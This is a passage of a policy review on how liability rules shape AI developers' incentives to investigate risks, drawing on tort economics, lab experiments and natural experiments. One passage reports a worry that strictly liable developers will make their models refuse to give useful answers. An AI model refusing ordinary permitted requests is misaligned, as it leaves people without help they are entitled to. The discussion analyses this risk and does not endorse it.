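If victims can always prove their case, a strictly liable firm in the first example pays $10 million if it does not test and $4 million if it does, the same as the costs to society. Shavell (1992) analysed this kind of decision in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. According to *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), he showed that strict liability leads firms to gather the socially best amount of information and to take the best amount of care. Under negligence, the result depends on whether courts consider only the care a firm took or also its decision not to gather more information.

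In the same example, a firm that has not tested sees a 10% chance of $100 million in harm, so spending $30 million to prevent an expected $10 million loss would be wasteful. If courts judge the firm only by what it knew, it was not careless and owes nothing, so it never tests. If courts instead ask whether it should have tested, they will find that it should have, so the firm tests to avoid liability.

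Courts could also judge the firm by the true risk, as though it had known. This would give the firm a reason to test, but its incentive may exceed the test's value to society. In related work, Louis Kaplow and Shavell showed that a firm that meets the standard of care escapes liability for the harm that remains. If $20 million of harm remained after the fix, the test would be worth $5 million to society but $7 million to the firm.

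American negligence law is closest to the second version for tests that everyone in the field knows because, as Choi explained, ignorance of a common technique is no defence. It is closer to the first for a line of inquiry that no competitor has tried.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that, under either rule, an insured firm may prefer not to know about a risk even if finding out is free. An uninformed firm can buy insurance at a price that reflects the average risk. A firm that investigates may learn that it is one of the dangerous ones and needs to spend far more on care, and a cautious firm may prefer to pay the average price rather than take that chance. Their model assumes that firms dislike risk, so it probably describes a start-up better than a company with hundreds of billions of dollars.

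### Wagner's argument about toxic products

Shavell's result depends on courts being able to establish what happened. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, examined cases in which they often can't, because someone exposed to a chemical may fall ill decades later with a cancer that has many possible causes. The victim needs research linking the chemical to the disease before she can file a complaint. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but it can generally avoid liability by doing none. If it does the research and finds a danger, it may face ruinous lawsuits, and courts don't reliably protect it even if its testing was exemplary.

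Wagner concluded that manufacturers rationally choose ignorance, and reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of chemicals in commerce. That figure is consistent with her theory but doesn't establish it, because testing costs money and, as she acknowledged, markets and regulators were also failing to make companies do it.

Wagner distinguishes two reasons why nobody knows whether a chemical is harmful. Sometimes science cannot find out. By the rule of three, showing that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million would take three million exposed animals, plus another three million for comparison. In other cases, an ordinary study would settle the question, but nobody has paid for it. Wagner calls this second kind "preventable" uncertainty. Courts leave victims to overcome both kinds, but she argues that manufacturers should be responsible for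 basic testing.

A company can also spend money to make its victims' case harder to prove. In the example, reducing *q* from 30% to 20% would save a firm that skipped the test $1 million, as much as the test costs. Wagner's later article, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2023), describes companies, especially in biomedicine, that have postponed or reduced liability by controlling research on their products.

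Wagner limits her claim to delayed harms that could have many causes. Causation is typically much easier to prove, she notes, for immediate injuries and for diseases so rare and distinctive that they point to a single substance. A chatbot conversation leaves a transcript, which the user or their family may be able to retrieve, so *q* could well be above 40% for a missed blood clot. It is probably much lower for a gradual effect on the mental health of many users, or for a cyberattack by someone who ran a freely downloadable model on their own computers. Under Wagner's theory, developers have the most reason to avoid studying harms like these last two.

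Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Catastrophic Liability*. They argue that thorough safety documentation reduces liability for responsible AI developers, and cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records can reduce liability for nuclear operators. They also cite a study which found that Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

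Documentation can help a developer in court, but the developer has reason to avoid creating it if it is likely to reveal a problem. A failure that happens once in a million uses has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 ordinary trials, so the developer can run those trials and show them to a jury with little risk of recording evidence against itself. Engineers who examine a strange complaint are far more likely to find a problem. A developer that fears its own records therefore has another reason to prefer aggregate testing to incident investigation, besides the difficulty of showing a court how carefully its engineers looked. This is an inference from the theory. The evidence on whether companies behave this way comes from studies of how they investigate under threat of lawsuits.

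### Bad news and customers

Firms also lose customers if they reveal that a product is dangerous. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how risky their products are, beginning with firms that face no liability. If disclosure is voluntary, firms announce good results and keep quiet about bad ones. Customers distrust silence, but they can't tell a firm that is hiding a bad result from one that never tested, so a silent firm keeps some of its sales. If disclosure is mandatory, a firm that gets a bad result loses those sales, so testing is less valuable and fewer firms do it.

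Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The firm earns $9 million if customers know it is safe and $1 million if they know it is dangerous. Under mandatory disclosure, customers assume that a firm with no results has not tested, and it earns $4 million. A test would raise its average profit to $5 million, so it will pay up to $1 million for one. Under voluntary disclosure, a silent firm may be hiding a bad result, so customers trust it less and it earns only $3 million. If it tests, it can publish a good result and earn $9 million, or withhold a bad one and still earn $3 million. A test would therefore raise its average profit to $6 million, so it will pay up to $3 million for one.

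Society may do better under voluntary disclosure if the extra good news it produces is worth more than the bad news that firms suppress. Polinsky and Shavell reach the same conclusion for negligence, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing and its customers still bear the remaining risk. They find that the disclosure rule makes no difference under strict liability. Customers expect full compensation, so they don't need to know the risk, and the firm includes the expected cost of compensation in the price.

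That last result is hard to apply to AI. It depends on every victim being fully compensated, which Wagner's argument gives reason to doubt. It also changes if customers can protect themselves, a case Polinsky and Shavell discuss separately with the example of a drug that may be safer when taken with meals. A chatbot user who knew about the breathlessness flaw could go to hospital, which is much better than suffering an embolism and collecting damages. The result for negligence is easier to apply to AI. A law that requires developers to disclose the dangers they find, but doesn't require them to look for any, gives them another reason not to look.

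### Risks unknown to science

Under some strict liability laws, including the European Union's rules on defective products, a producer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The usual argument for this defence is that liability cannot make a firm prevent something nobody could have foreseen. That is true if knowledge is fixed, but firms can add to it.

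Suppose no test exists yet for the hazard in the first example, and developing one would cost $1 million. With the defence, a firm that does no research owes nothing, even if victims can prove that its product injured them. Doing the research would cost the firm $4 million on average, so it leaves the hazard undiscovered. Without the defence, a strictly liable firm would do the research whenever *q* was above 40%.

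The effect of the defence depends on its wording. A defence that covered whatever the firm did not know would also excuse it for skipping a $1 million test that already existed. A defence limited to what nobody could have discovered gives firms a reason to run known tests, but not to invent new ones. This narrower defence can also be difficult to apply. The legal scholar Mary Lyndon, whom Wagner quotes, argued that a harm may come as a surprise because of choices the innovator made during development, not because it was hard to discover.

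This is a particular problem in AI because, as Ramakrishnan emphasises, most of the leading expertise is inside the companies that build the models. The state of scientific knowledge about a model's failures therefore depends largely on what those companies choose to study and publish. A developer that published a way to detect a new kind of failure could end the defence for itself and its competitors. Negligence has a milder version of this problem because, according to Choi, developers are not expected to use research that the field has not yet absorbed.

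### Which rule discourages knowledge more

Ramakrishnan thinks liability of any kind discourages developers from investigating. Strict liability is worse in one respect, because victims don't have to prove fault, which makes evidence of causation worth more to them. Negligence is worse in another, because victims also need evidence of fault, and the firm's records may supply it.

Suppose that victims without the firm's records have a 30% chance of proving causation and, if they succeed, a 50% chance of proving fault. An internal report could raise either chance to 90%. Their chances of winning are then:

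| Evidence | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| No internal report | 30% | 15% |
| Report that helps prove causation | 90% | 45% |
| Report that helps prove causation and fault | 90% | 81% |

Evidence of causation adds 60 percentage points under strict liability and 30 under negligence. Evidence of fault then adds 36 points under negligence and nothing under strict liability. But a strictly liable firm still has reason to fear evidence of fault, because it can lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Ramakrishnan therefore considers strict liability a partial solution at most. Legislatures could abolish those awards, but he thinks that would do too much harm, because ordinary compensation alone often gives firms too little reason to take care.

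Ramakrishnan's main example of the problem with strict liability is a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights for anyone to download. If criminals use the downloaded model in a cyberattack, victims will struggle to show which model was used. The developer's logs might have shown this if the model had stayed on its own servers. Under both strict liability and negligence, the developer therefore has a reason to choose the more dangerous form of release. Under negligence, it also has a reason to hesitate, because a jury might find that choice careless. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability gives it no such reason.

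He is right about decisions like this one, in which a firm can avoid creating evidence at little cost. The decision to test is different because it also depends on what the firm would pay if it stayed ignorant. Suppose victims have a 50% chance of proving causation without the firm's records. In the first example, ignorance then has an expected cost of $5 million under strict liability, so the firm tests. Under negligence, victims must also prove fault. If they have a 50% chance of doing that too, the expected cost falls to $2.5 million, and the firm doesn't test. Negligence does as well as strict liability here only if juries readily treat the failure to test as fault.

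Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira (2022), in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, defend negligence on a different ground, that it produces information about companies' conduct. In Ramakrishnan's account of their argument, a victim who must prove fault has to investigate how the company made its decisions, what precautions it considered and what it traded against safety. Lawsuits then make this conduct public, which can damage the company's reputation and prompt regulators to act. A victim who can win without proving fault has less reason to investigate. Ramakrishnan cites research on American car recalls which found that private lawyers' investigations helped start some of them.

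He objects that it may be wrong to make an injured person with a strong claim pay for a longer lawsuit so that the public can learn something. He also objects that victims will often look for evidence of fault anyway, because it can increase their damages. Families suing OpenAI have already done this by alleging that the company rushed its safety testing.

The second objection is convincing for suits over deaths, where punitive damages could be large, but less so for small claims. Companies can also settle to keep damaging information from the public. A more serious problem for Jacob and Shapira is that a lawsuit can expose only records that exist. If managers expect lawyers to read every incident report, they may ask for fewer reports. Disputes over fault could therefore reveal much about known dangers, including warnings that executives ignored, while discouraging the work that would uncover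 unknown ones.

### Making ignorance more expensive

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could change these incentives by increasing damages. A developer would pay more than the victim's loss if it lost a lawsuit over a harm that it had not discovered and disclosed, or had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose.

In the first example, a firm that would otherwise ignore the hazard at *q* = 20% would test if the damages for untested hazards were doubled. At *q* = 5%, the damages would have to be eight times the harm, or $800 million, and at 1%, $4 billion. The extra damages must be largest for the harms that are hardest to prove, and a firm that cannot pay them will not respond. If the firm also has to disclose injuries that have already happened, its existing victims will be able to prove their cases more easily, so the extra damages must be higher still.

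A second proposal would impose penalties or extra damages on developers that lose a lawsuit and had not periodically hired competent, independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk. Courts would find this easier to apply, since they can verify a contract with an evaluator more readily than the thoroughness of an internal search. But a developer that prefers not to know would also prefer an undemanding evaluator. Ramakrishnan observes that the leading independent testers depend on developers' voluntary cooperation for access to models, and that many of these testers were founded by former employees of the developers, who may still own shares in them. An evaluator could satisfy the law by running large standard tests that have little chance of finding a rare failure.

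For catastrophes, he suggests making officers and directors personally liable if the company had no such evaluators, so that they would have something to lose even if the catastrophe would bankrupt the company. He also proposes penalties for developers that cause a catastrophe after failing to use a safety measure that a comparable developer had adopted, if the omission plausibly contributed. These penalties would help spread known precautions but wouldn't give anyone a reason to discover new ones.

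Protected reporting takes the opposite approach by reducing the liability a firm risks when it investigates. The law would let a firm report an incident to a regulator or safety body and would bar victims from using the investigation in court. Suppose victims then have the same chance of proof, *q*, as they would without an investigation. How much the protection helps depends on how much harm has already happened and what the fix costs. The table compares the earlier incident with one that has a cheaper fix, keeping the 10% chance that the hazard is real, the $100 million total harm and the $1 million cost of investigating.

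| Incident | Firm investigates if *q* is above, without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million of harm already done, $30 million fix | 56% | 50% |
| $50 million of harm already done, $2 million fix | 52% | 24% |

Protection makes little difference with the expensive fix, because the firm mainly wants to avoid paying for it. With the cheap fix, the firm mainly wants to avoid helping past victims sue, and protection removes most of that worry. Some AI failures may also be cheap to fix, if a developer can correct them with a new filter or a small amount of retraining.

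But protection deprives people already injured of evidence that might have won their case, and it gives the firm less reason to act on what it finds. In the first incident, the firm would repair a confirmed hazard only if *q* were above 37.5%, whereas without protection its own records would have made the repair worthwhile. Protected reporting therefore works best if the body that receives the reports can order repairs.

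Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully offset the incentive not to know. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their models' risks, and to let officials or independent experts check that they do it well. In the first example, an order to run the $1 million test would solve the problem. But a regulator can order a specific test only if it knows what to test for. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules make bicycle manufacturers test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and make mattress manufacturers test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. Similarly, a regulator could require developers to test a model on ten thousand medical questions and miss the one about sport and breathlessness.

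## Laboratory experiments on care under different liability rules

Experimenters can test parts of this theory by giving people money, a chance of causing an accident and a rule about who pays for it, then recording how much they spend on precautions. This lets the experimenters see every precaution, whereas researchers studying real firms often see only the accidents.

Participants in the experiments choose precautions that have a single, known purpose. The experiments therefore measure how much care people take, but not whether they would rather test a system many times or investigate one failure. Most participants are students who decide alone, for a few euros, without lawyers, insurers or shareholders. The results are therefore better evidence of whether a rule changes behaviour, and in which direction, than of how much it would change a company's behaviour.

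### Care with and without liability

*Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment that came closest to reproducing the basic economic model. The researchers recruited 192 undergraduates in Jena, Germany, and gave 40 tokens to each of the 180 who did best on a short arithmetic task. In each round, a student had a 5% chance of causing an accident that would wipe out another student's money, and could pay one token to cut that chance to 1%. Some students owed nothing after an accident, some were strictly liable, and some were liable only if they had not paid for the precaution.

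Students bought the precaution 50% of the time without liability, 66% under strict liability and 70% under negligence. Both rules increased care significantly, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. In theory, nobody should buy the precaution without liability and everybody should buy it under either rule.

The shortfall from 100% is only weak evidence against the model, because mistakes cost students little. If the victim had 30 tokens, a strictly liable student who skipped the precaution saved one token but added 1.2 tokens of expected damages, a net loss of about three euro cents.

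More surprisingly, half of the choices were careful even when carelessness cost nothing. Without liability, students who rated themselves as more selfish were less likely to buy the precaution, by about 16 percentage points for each step on a seven-point scale. That relationship disappeared under both liability rules, so liability seems to have increased care mainly among the more selfish students. If competition makes companies behave more like those students, liability may affect companies more than these averages suggest.

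An older experiment, Kornhauser and Schotter's *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (1990), did find a difference between the rules. It let participants choose from a range of care levels instead of only whether to take care. According to Angelova and colleagues, participants under negligence complied steadily for 35 rounds when the legal standard was at or slightly above the best level of care. Under strict liability, they spent too much on care in the early rounds and too little in the final ones.

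The range of choices could explain why the two experiments disagree. Under negligence, people can aim for the legal standard, while under strict liability they have to work out the best amount of care themselves, which is harder when there are more than two options. AI developers have far more than two, so Kornhauser and Schotter's design is closer to their situation in this respect. But both experiments made negligence unrealistically simple, because participants knew the standard and the experimenter could check without error whether they had met it. Real developers don't know exactly what standard a jury will apply, and juries can make mistakes about whether it was met.

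### When the law catches only some of the harm

Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019), in *Laws and Norms*, studied what happens when people who cause harm sometimes escape paying. Their 196 participants, in Québec and Strasbourg, played in groups of four. Each round, a participant chose between a harmless action that earned 6 tokens and a harmful one that earned 14, 16, 20 or 22, depending on luck. The harmful action cost the other three players 4 tokens each, so it raised the group's total earnings when it earned 20 or 22 and lowered them otherwise.

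Participants who chose the harmful action owed 12 tokens in compensation under strict liability, but under negligence they owed it only if the action was bad for the group. The experimenters always enforced the rule in some sessions and enforced it half the time in others. The table shows how often participants chose the harmful action.

| Rule | Earns 14 (bad for group) | Earns 16 (bad for group) | Earns 20 (good for group) | Earns 22 (good for group) |
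|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, always enforced | 10% | 18% | 83% | 91% |
| Negligence, always enforced | 15% | 15% | 94% | 97% |
| Strict liability, enforced half the time | 42% | 64% | 84% | 97% |
| Negligence, enforced half the time | 54% | 75% | 99% | 99% |

Without any liability, participants chose the harmful action 88% of the time when it earned 14 tokens and 97% when it earned 16. Under half-enforced liability, many participants gave it up, especially when the rule was strict liability. Only an extremely risk-averse person would have done so for financial reasons, because the expected damages were 6 tokens and the harmful action earned at least 8 tokens more than the harmless one.

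The theory that firms stay ignorant when victims have little chance of proving their case treats a 50% chance of escaping liability as equivalent to halving the damages. These participants behaved better than that equivalence implies. Deffains and colleagues estimate that people gave a loss to others 28% of the weight they gave their own loss when there was no liability, 37% under negligence and 50% under strict liability. A more detailed analysis, which allowed for differences between individuals, also found more concern for others under both rules than without liability, but could not reliably distinguish the effects of the two rules.

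In a 2016 experiment by Eisenberg and Engel, a negligence rule reduced harm in three ways: it activated norms of conduct, exposed people to blame and made them pay damages. The first two effects might be weaker in a company, where an engineer who skips an investigation may never meet a victim or hear about a lawsuit.

Strict liability also led some participants to give up a harmful action that would have left them better off even after paying compensation. With full enforcement, when the action earned 20 tokens, participants gave it up 17% of the time under strict liability, compared with 6% under negligence. Ramakrishnan worries that strictly liable developers will refuse to give useful answers because they receive only part of the benefit. Some participants in this experiment held back even though they kept the whole benefit, so overcaution could be somewhat worse than his argument implies.

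### Bankruptcy and caps

In half of their sessions, Angelova and colleagues gave the victim 50 tokens, more than the student who caused the accident could pay. This had no significant effect on care. Under strict liability, students bought the precaution 64% of the time when they could not pay in full and 68% when they could. Under negligence, the figures were 72% and 69%.

The results leave open whether bankruptcy affects care. The students always had at least 35 tokens to lose, and the precaution was worth buying for anyone with more than 25 under strict liability or 20 under negligence, so the theory predicted no effect. A test would have needed much poorer participants, including some with between 20 and 25 tokens, for whom only a negligence rule should have made care worthwhile.

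*Efficiency of sharing liability rules* (Garcia, Jacob and Lambert, 2021) did find an effect. Participants acted as pairs of firms that jointly caused pollution and could pay to reduce the damage. Firms that couldn't cover their share invested too little, and solvent firms paired with insolvent ones invested too much. This happened whether each firm owed only its own half or a solvent firm also had to pay what its partner could not. In AI, a large developer might likewise do extra safety work if it shared liability with a start-up that built a product on its model. That would help only with failures the developer could prevent.

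A third experiment found that a cap on liability can increase care. *Risk, Ambiguity and Efficient Liability Rules* (Lampach, Boun My and Spaeter, 2016) reports a study of strict liability with 160 students in Strasbourg. Each round, a student had 80 tokens and could spend some to make an accident less likely. An accident cost the victim 90 tokens. Without a cap, the student had to pay all 90, if necessary out of a separate fund. With the cap, the student paid only what was left of the 80 tokens. Students who knew the odds spent an average of 23 tokens on precautions without the cap and 33 with it. Spending 20 and 40 tokens, respectively, would have maximised their expected earnings.

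The cap had this effect because it made precautions cheaper. A student with capped liability lost all their remaining tokens after an accident, so spending a token on precautions left them with less only if no accident happened. Accidents were very common in this experiment. A student who took no precautions had an 87% chance of one, and a student who spent 40 tokens had a 38% chance. If the chance were one in a thousand, the cap would make precautions only a tenth of a percent cheaper, and its reduction in damages would matter far more. The mechanism also requires the cap to equal whatever the firm has left. If a law sets a fixed maximum that the firm can afford, money spent on safety doesn't reduce what the firm owes.

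The theoretical prediction was also less clear-cut than it looks. With the cap, the payoffs imply average earnings of 24.84 tokens for a student who spent 40 on precautions and 24.81 for one who spent 20, so students had almost no financial reason to prefer one to the other.

In other sessions run by Lampach and colleagues, students didn't know the exact odds and spent about 29 tokens on average, with or without the cap. AI developers rarely know the odds of a serious failure either. Neither this result nor the one with known odds gives much reason to think a cap would make developers more careful.

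### Competition between developers

Unlike the experiments above, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people behave when a more reckless rival could overtake them. It paired 338 online participants as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, safe development moved a company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and brought higher immediate earnings. The company that went furthest won a large prize, but a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. For a winner that had chosen unsafe development in every round, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Choosing safe development in some rounds reduced that chance proportionally.

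The experiment did not include liability, and a participant's setback hurt nobody else. Still, a higher chance of losing everything should discourage unsafe development in much the same way as higher expected damages. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often participants chose unsafe development. They were more likely to choose it if their rival had just done so and, on weaker evidence, if they had fallen behind. The researchers had not planned these last two analyses in advance, so both findings need repeating.

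The game's rules may partly explain the effect of falling behind. Only winners and companies tied for first could suffer a setback, so a company that was behind had less to lose by taking risks, like a firm close to bankruptcy. If real developers respond to each other as these participants did, larger damages might have little effect while a rival is taking risks with safety. However, liability would normally apply to the rival too, and if it made one developer more careful, others might follow.

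Other recent experiments on AI liability measure how people assign blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 online participants act as jurors and divide fault among the victim, the user and the company that deployed a generative AI system. In *AI and Increased Medical Liability?*, members of the public and German physicians judge doctors who accept or reject an AI system's advice. Such judgments can affect the damages a developer expects to pay, but these experiments don't measure how much care the developer would take in response.

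### Rare events that people have not experienced

The experimenters usually told participants how likely an accident was, but firms often have to judge this from their own history. People who learn about risks from experience tend to give rare events too little weight.

*Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev, 2004) reports an experiment with 100 students. One problem offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is a slightly larger loss on average. Some students read a description of the options. Others learned about them by pressing two buttons, each of which showed a random outcome from one option, as many times as they liked before choosing. Of the students who read the description, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned from experience.

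Small samples explain much of the difference between described and experienced risks. Students typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total, or seven or eight times per button. Someone who samples a 10% risk seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the bad outcome. In 2018, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig reviewed later experiments with more than 6,000 participants and again found a difference. Small samples were the largest cause, but some difference remained even when people had seen each outcome about as often as its probability predicted.

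The liability experiments give mixed evidence on how people react to accidents when they already know the odds. Angelova and colleagues found that neither a student's own accidents nor other people's changed later spending on care. In Lampach and colleagues' experiment, students spent slightly more on care in the round after an accident.

These findings predict that a firm that has never had a serious accident will take too little care. Suppose 100 companies each have a 2% chance of a disaster every year. After ten years, about 82 of them will have had none, though all 100 face the same risk. If the managers of those 82 rely on experience, most will underestimate the risk and spend too little on prevention. Strict liability won't fully correct this, because a firm that underestimates the probability of a disaster also underestimates the damages it should expect to pay. Raising damages has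 little effect on managers who think the probability is close to zero.

A negligence rule depends less on the firm's own estimate of the risk, since managers can follow a safety standard without believing that an accident is likely. This advantage applies only to precautions courts already expect. Companies can also correct their estimates with data from the rest of their industry, which the students who learned from experience did not have. There may be no such data for a kind of AI disaster that has never happened.

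A large AI developer handles so many conversations that it encounters many failures that are rare per use, and it can learn how often they happen if someone recognises the cases. It is more likely to give too little weight to failures that nobody has noticed and disasters that haven't occurred. Investigating a minor incident could help with both by giving managers a concrete description of how something worse might happen. The students who read about a 10% risk took it much more seriously than those who had to discover it for themselves.

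## Studies of industries where liability changed

Companies have far more at stake than students in experiments involving a few euros, but researchers cannot randomly assign them liability rules. Legislatures and courts sometimes change the rule for some firms but not others, creating a natural experiment in which researchers can compare the two groups.

### What a natural experiment can detect

Economists use a calculation called difference-in-differences to separate the effect of a liability change from other trends. In a hypothetical example, one state caps damages for medical injuries, and injuries there rise from 100 to 112 per 10,000 patients. The cap may not be the cause, since hospitals everywhere could be getting busier. In neighbouring states without a cap, injuries rise from 90 to 95 over the same years. If injuries in the first state would also have risen by 5 without the cap,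 the cap accounts for the other 7.

This comparison assumes that outcomes in the two groups would have followed the same trend if the law had not changed. Researchers can check whether they did so in earlier years. But the assumption fails if whatever led to the new law was also changing the outcome. For example, a legislature might act after a run of bad accidents, and accidents might then have fallen even without the new law.

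The method also needs many events. Suppose 25 states change their law, 25 do not, and each state normally has a 1% chance of a disaster each year. Over ten years, the unchanged states can expect 2.5 disasters, and the other 25 can expect five if the new law doubles the risk. But the states that changed their law would have an 11% chance of five or more disasters even if the law had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 70 disasters in all, which would take about 90 years. To detect a 10% change, they would need about 3,500 disasters.

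Several of the effects economists have found are around 10%. Economists could detect effects this small because they counted things that happen often, such as toxic releases, hospital injuries and small plane crashes.

### Strict liability compared with negligence

American hazardous waste clean-up laws allow a direct comparison of strict liability with a rule that requires the state to prove negligence or worse. Of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, 28 had made polluters strictly liable under their own clean-up programmes by 1987, and another 14 did so by 1995. Alberini and Austin (1999) compared the number of people injured by chemical spills in each state each year from 1987 to 1995, excluding spills during transport.

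After adjusting for industry and population, the researchers first found that strict-liability states had more than twice as many injuries as similar negligence states. When they compared each state with itself over time, strict liability was still associated with about 40% more injuries.

But states that had suffered many spills were also more likely to adopt strict liability. Alberini and Austin therefore used each state's past spills, industries, education levels and politics to predict whether it would have strict liability. They then related injuries to that prediction instead of to the actual law. With this correction, strict liability cut injuries by about half.

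This estimate deserves some suspicion because the correction changes it from a doubling to a halving. The correction assumes that past spills affect later injuries only through the law, but a state with many ageing chemical plants will keep having accidents under any rule. That flaw would probably make strict liability look worse than it is, so it doesn't explain the halving. In another check, injuries fell by about 10% in the five years after a state adopted strict liability, but this calculation did not account for nationwide trends.

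The averages combine different patterns for small and large firms. In strict-liability states, a 1% increase in the number of small manufacturing plants (those with fewer than 20 employees) was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of larger plants made no difference. In negligence states, injuries rose with the number of larger plants instead. Companies may have responded to strict liability by passing dangerous work to small firms that could not pay for an accident. Alberini and Austin cite Ringleb and Wiggins, who found that small firms moved into the industries with the most liability for workers' long-term illnesses. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (1998), also by Alberini and Austin, found the same pattern for spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine, but the liability rule did not help to explain the number of solvent spills.

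This evidence bears more directly on disasters than most. The average state had 13 injuries a year, with a standard deviation of 54, so a few very bad spills probably caused a large share of the injuries. A handful of accidents could therefore have changed the result. Alberini and Austin also had no data on what firms spent on safety, so they could not tell whether strictly liable firms tested more, investigated more or bought better valves.

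### Firms that can leave the bill to others

A firm can't pay more than its assets are worth, and the law affects how easily firms can exploit that limit. The Supreme Court made it easier in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), when it ruled that a parent company is liable as an operator of a subsidiary's toxic site only if the parent directly ran the site. Before then, courts in some parts of the country made a parent pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. Clean-ups of sites on the federal priority list cost an average of $43 million.

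Akey and Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) compared subsidiaries' plants in regions where parent companies gained protection from liability with plants in regions that already had a narrow liability rule. In the five years after the decision, the plants whose parent companies gained protection released 5–9% more toxic chemicals to the ground.

The plants could have polluted more by producing more or by taking less care. According to Akey and Appel's 2020 draft, output and employment did not measurably change, but the plants made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their equipment and production processes. The extra pollution therefore came from taking less care. It was concentrated in subsidiaries that were already less able to pay, as the economic model predicts, and in companies whose executives gained more from a volatile share price.

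This is one of the few studies that measured precautions as well as harm. Operating practices such as better record-keeping, which are the closest thing in the data to tracking failures, did not change, perhaps because companies cut expensive precautions first and have little reason to drop cheap ones. The study covers routine pollution, which plants release every year, so it cannot show whether explosions or other rare accidents became more likely.

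The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes a later study of chemical companies, which found that each extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. But companies choose their own structure, so those with dirtier businesses may choose more layers.

Texas moved in the opposite direction in 2001, when it began to require oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance, in effect a bond, for environmental damage that they could not cover themselves. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the effect, using large drillers as a comparison group because they could already pay for most of the damage they might do. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Risky business* (2019), small drillers committed noticeably fewer violations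 of water-protection rules after the change, while large drillers' violations hardly changed.

Part of the improvement came from firms closing. Insurers set each premium according to the driller's finances and safety record, and the small drillers with the worst records left the market. Most of their production passed to larger firms with better records, although some high-cost production stopped altogether. Boomhower's results are good evidence that firms take more care, or close, when they can no longer leave others to pay for the damage they cause. The results are also relevant to large harms, because the insurance covered damage that small drillers could not have paid for. However, he could measure only violations and similar environmental outcomes, not catastrophic blowouts.

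Companies have also left clean-up costs behind by selling oil and gas wells. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that American wells change hands often, and that low-earning wells are especially likely to go to firms with lower revenues. After a sale, the wells produce about as much as similar wells that weren't sold, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates drilling there, counted 10,029 orphaned wells in August 2025. By April 2026 there were over 12,000, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026). An AI developer could do something similar by licensing a risky model to a start-up with few assets, unless the law kept the developer liable.

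### Damage caps and injured patients

Medical malpractice reform offers the most direct evidence on damage caps. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped damages for pain, suffering and other noneconomic losses. Patients could still recover medical costs and lost wages in full. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compared hospitals in these states with hospitals in states that did not adopt caps. It used Patient Safety Indicators, a federal agency's measures of harmful events in hospitals, many of them preventable with better care. Preventable injuries became more common after the caps.

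Paik, Black and Hyman found strong evidence that the caps reduced both the number of claims against doctors and hospitals and the payout per claim, according to an abstract reproduced by Public Citizen. The hospital results do not settle whether liability deters carelessness more generally. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, reports that nearly a dozen studies of motor accidents have given mixed answers.

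Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black studied the same generation of caps in *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* but found no evidence that they affected mortality. Perhaps doctors become less careful only when a mistake might injure a patient but is unlikely to kill. But an increase in fatal mistakes would also be very hard to detect in total deaths. If preventable errors caused 2% of deaths and a cap made those errors 10% more common, total deaths would rise by only 0.2%.

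Moghtaderi and colleagues also measured testing, which almost none of these studies do. They found that imaging rates rose after a cap on damages, even though doctors often say that they order unnecessary scans because they fear lawsuits. Rates of cardiac procedures did not rise and probably fell. The researchers point out that liability encourages doctors to order tests that might protect them in court, but also makes them avoid risky patients and procedures. When the threat of lawsuits recedes, doctors may take on more of those patients and need more tests for them. The result is weak evidence about how much AI developers would test, because a scan examines one patient while a developer's test examines a model that millions of people use, but it does show that one cannot assume more liability means more testing.

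Reforms that nominally reduce liability can have opposite effects on care. In *First Do No Harm?* (2008), Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod examined records of American births from 1989 to 2001. Caps on noneconomic damages led to more labour complications and caesarean sections, while limits on joint and several liability led to fewer of both.

Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole award from any one of the parties at fault. If a doctor is 80% responsible for a $1 million injury and the hospital 20%, the patient can collect all $1 million from the hospital, which then has to pursue the doctor for his share. Under a rule that limits each party to its own share, the patient has to collect $800,000 from the doctor. Total payments may fall because some doctors cannot pay, but the doctor is more likely to bear the cost of his mistakes, whereas a cap on damages reduces what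 he owes.

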